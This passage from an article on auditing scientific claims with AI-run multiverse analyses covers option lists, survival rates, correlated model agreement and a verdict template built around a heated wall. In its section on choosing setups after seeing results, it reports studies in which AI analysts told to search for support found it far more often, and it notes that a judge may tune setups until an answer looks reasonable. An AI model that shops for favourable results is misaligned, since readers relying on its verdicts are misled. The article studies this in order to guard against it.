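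The grading still involves judgement. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole procedure, the two assessments agreed on 221 of the 334 options they shared, and on the overall verdict for six of the ten papers. For one paper, the survival rate was 10 per cent in the first assessment and 46 per cent in the second, because GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed a correction that the first system had applied in every run. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models.

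Balaji and colleagues instead build the list from finished analyses. Their system reads each analyst's code and report, extracts the decisions, and groups those that answer the same question. This can reveal "silent decisions", which are in the code but not in the report. They point out that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs fell outside a list fixed in advance. But the method misses a choice if every analyst accepts the same default, as the builders of both the original reservoir model and one rebuilt from it could have done.

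A judge has a firmer basis for its list than most statisticians do, because the claim and its context determine which options are admissible. It should publish both the options it ran and those it rejected, and quote the words in the claim that justify each decision. A reader who thinks the wall could stand in a gale can then object to that one entry without rejecting the whole audit.

### Counting specifications that aren't equal

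A survival rate is not a probability, because it depends on how finely the judge divides the options. Adding h = 3, 4 and 5 to the small multiverse raises the rate from four in six to ten in twelve, though the wall is no more likely to stay hot. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their rate counts near-duplicates separately and leaves out specifications that no agent proposed.

The quality of the specifications can matter more than their number. In one of the ten papers, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published conclusion. But 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the supposed cause happened, so something else probably produced it.

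Weights can help when they come from data. If weather station records show that the wind exceeds 9 metres per second for 5 per cent of the year, the judge can report that the face is probably below 60 °C for about that much of the year. Without such data, weighting every specification equally is itself an assumption, and it's safer to report the flip point, which doesn't depend on how many values the judge tries on either side.

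### The cost of many runs

Gao and Xiao's assessments cost $28 to $96 per paper and took two to five hours of agent time. The human study that inspired their trial took about 27 person-years of work. But recalculating a statistic is usually quick, whereas one simulation can take hours. Ten choices with three options each give 59,049 combinations. Running them all on a single machine, at one hour per run, would take almost seven years.

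A judge rarely needs to run every combination of choices. It can first drop the choices that can't affect the observable, then search for the point where the verdict flips instead of testing every value on a grid. Because the face always gets cooler as h rises, the judge can test the middle of the range, keep the half that contains the flip, and repeat. Eight such runs narrow the range from 2–250 W/m²K to a width of about 1 W/m²K.

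### Copies that agree

Ten runs of the same language model may agree only because they repeat one misreading, in which case their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single run. In one factory task, for example, every attempt doubled a demand that had already doubled. The four SPE11 results with the misplaced well likewise count as only one independent judgment about where the well should be.

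In Gao and Xiao's trial, all 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend to the market data. None used the method based on relative changes that 58 per cent of the human teams had chosen, although the wording of the instructions may partly explain this. The agents' choices also differed by model. When asked about market efficiency, 87 per cent of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents chose one kind of measure, and every Claude Opus 4.6 agent chose another. A judge that used only Opus would have found complete agreement and missed this difference.

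Asking one model to play several experts is a weak remedy. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), which applies multiverse analysis to open-ended questions, cites evidence that language models give similar answers even when told to adopt different views. Using models from different developers helps more, but they may still have learned the same conventions from the same textbooks. A few specifications written by people can reveal a convention that all the models share.

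Agents that see each other's work can also reach false agreement. In Gao and Xiao's trial, written reviews by other agents hardly changed the spread of results, but after the agents read the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80 to 99 per cent within some groups of measures. Gao and Xiao attribute most of this to imitation. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87 per cent switched to shares, and 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. A judge should therefore collect the specifications before the agents see each other's work.

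### Choosing a setup after seeing the results

The wider the admissible range, the easier it is to pick a favourable result. A claimant who runs h = 5 and h = 50 can publish either 89 °C or 50 °C, and a reader will find no error in the calculation. A judge can do the same without intending to deceive if it keeps adjusting the setup until the answer looks reasonable.

Bertran and colleagues measured how easily instructions can steer AI analysts. Telling them that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. But analysts told to search hard for support found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the data, than analysts told that the hypothesis was implausible. Removing the runs that the checking model rejected narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Each remaining run was acceptable on its own, so reviewing only the published run wouldn't reveal the search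 behind it.

The usual protection is to publish a dated specification before running anything, so that there is evidence if the judge later changes the observable, the threshold or the range of h to rescue a verdict. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes stricter rules for agents that reassess 324 papers. One agent fixes the alternatives and the statistical test before any agent estimates an alternative. The agents that prepare the data may not calculate the effect in question, and no agent may read published criticism of the paper being reassessed.

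Publishing first works less well for simulations than for experiments. A medical researcher can't see the results of a trial that hasn't started, but a claimant can run a simulation privately, choose the setup that most favours the claim and then register it as a plan. For a problem as simple as the wall, the claimant doesn't need a secret run, because a low h obviously favours a hot face. It's therefore better if someone with no stake in the verdict chooses the range, and if the computing system, rather than the judge, records every run.

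Publishing a specification early also preserves its mistakes, such as a misread boundary condition, so the judge must be free to correct them. In one of Gao and Xiao's assessments, a reviewing agent found that a comparison meant to use dates away from a policy change overlapped the change. The system had good reason to move the dates, but doing so changed the result from not significant to significant. Gao and Xiao report both versions, and a judge should do the same whenever a correction changes the verdict.

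### A verdict that states its range

A judge can report the result of such an audit in a short, fixed format. For the wall "cooled by air", with the original tolerance of 1 °C, the report could read as follows:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Verdict on the claim as written | undetermined, because the air speed is missing |
| Reading tested | the outer face's temperature once it has stopped changing |
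| Supported | h below 28.5 W/m²K, which includes still air |
| Too close to call | h from 28.5 to 31.5 |
| Refuted | h above 31.5, roughly a fresh breeze or stronger |
| Held fixed | conductivity, thickness, inner face at 100 °C, air at 20 °C |
| Other choice varied | if h excludes radiation, the limits fall by about 6 |
| Why no value of h was missed | the temperature always falls as h rises |
| Not examined | moisture, corners, uneven heating |
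| Fixed before the first run | observable, threshold, tolerance, range of h |
| Later changes | none |

The entry "not examined" is needed because a range covers only the choices that the judge varied. Some choices, such as the water model, also have no numerical scale. For a claim about freezing, the judge would list the water models that support the claim and those that refute it, and say which of them other scientists had tested near the melting point.

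The form also shows the claimant what information to add. If the claimant replies that the wall stands in still air, the judge can change the first entry to "supported in still air" without another run. If the claimant reports a wind of 9 metres per second, the case is too close to the flip point to be decided by the rough rule about wind speed, and the judge needs a measured value of h.
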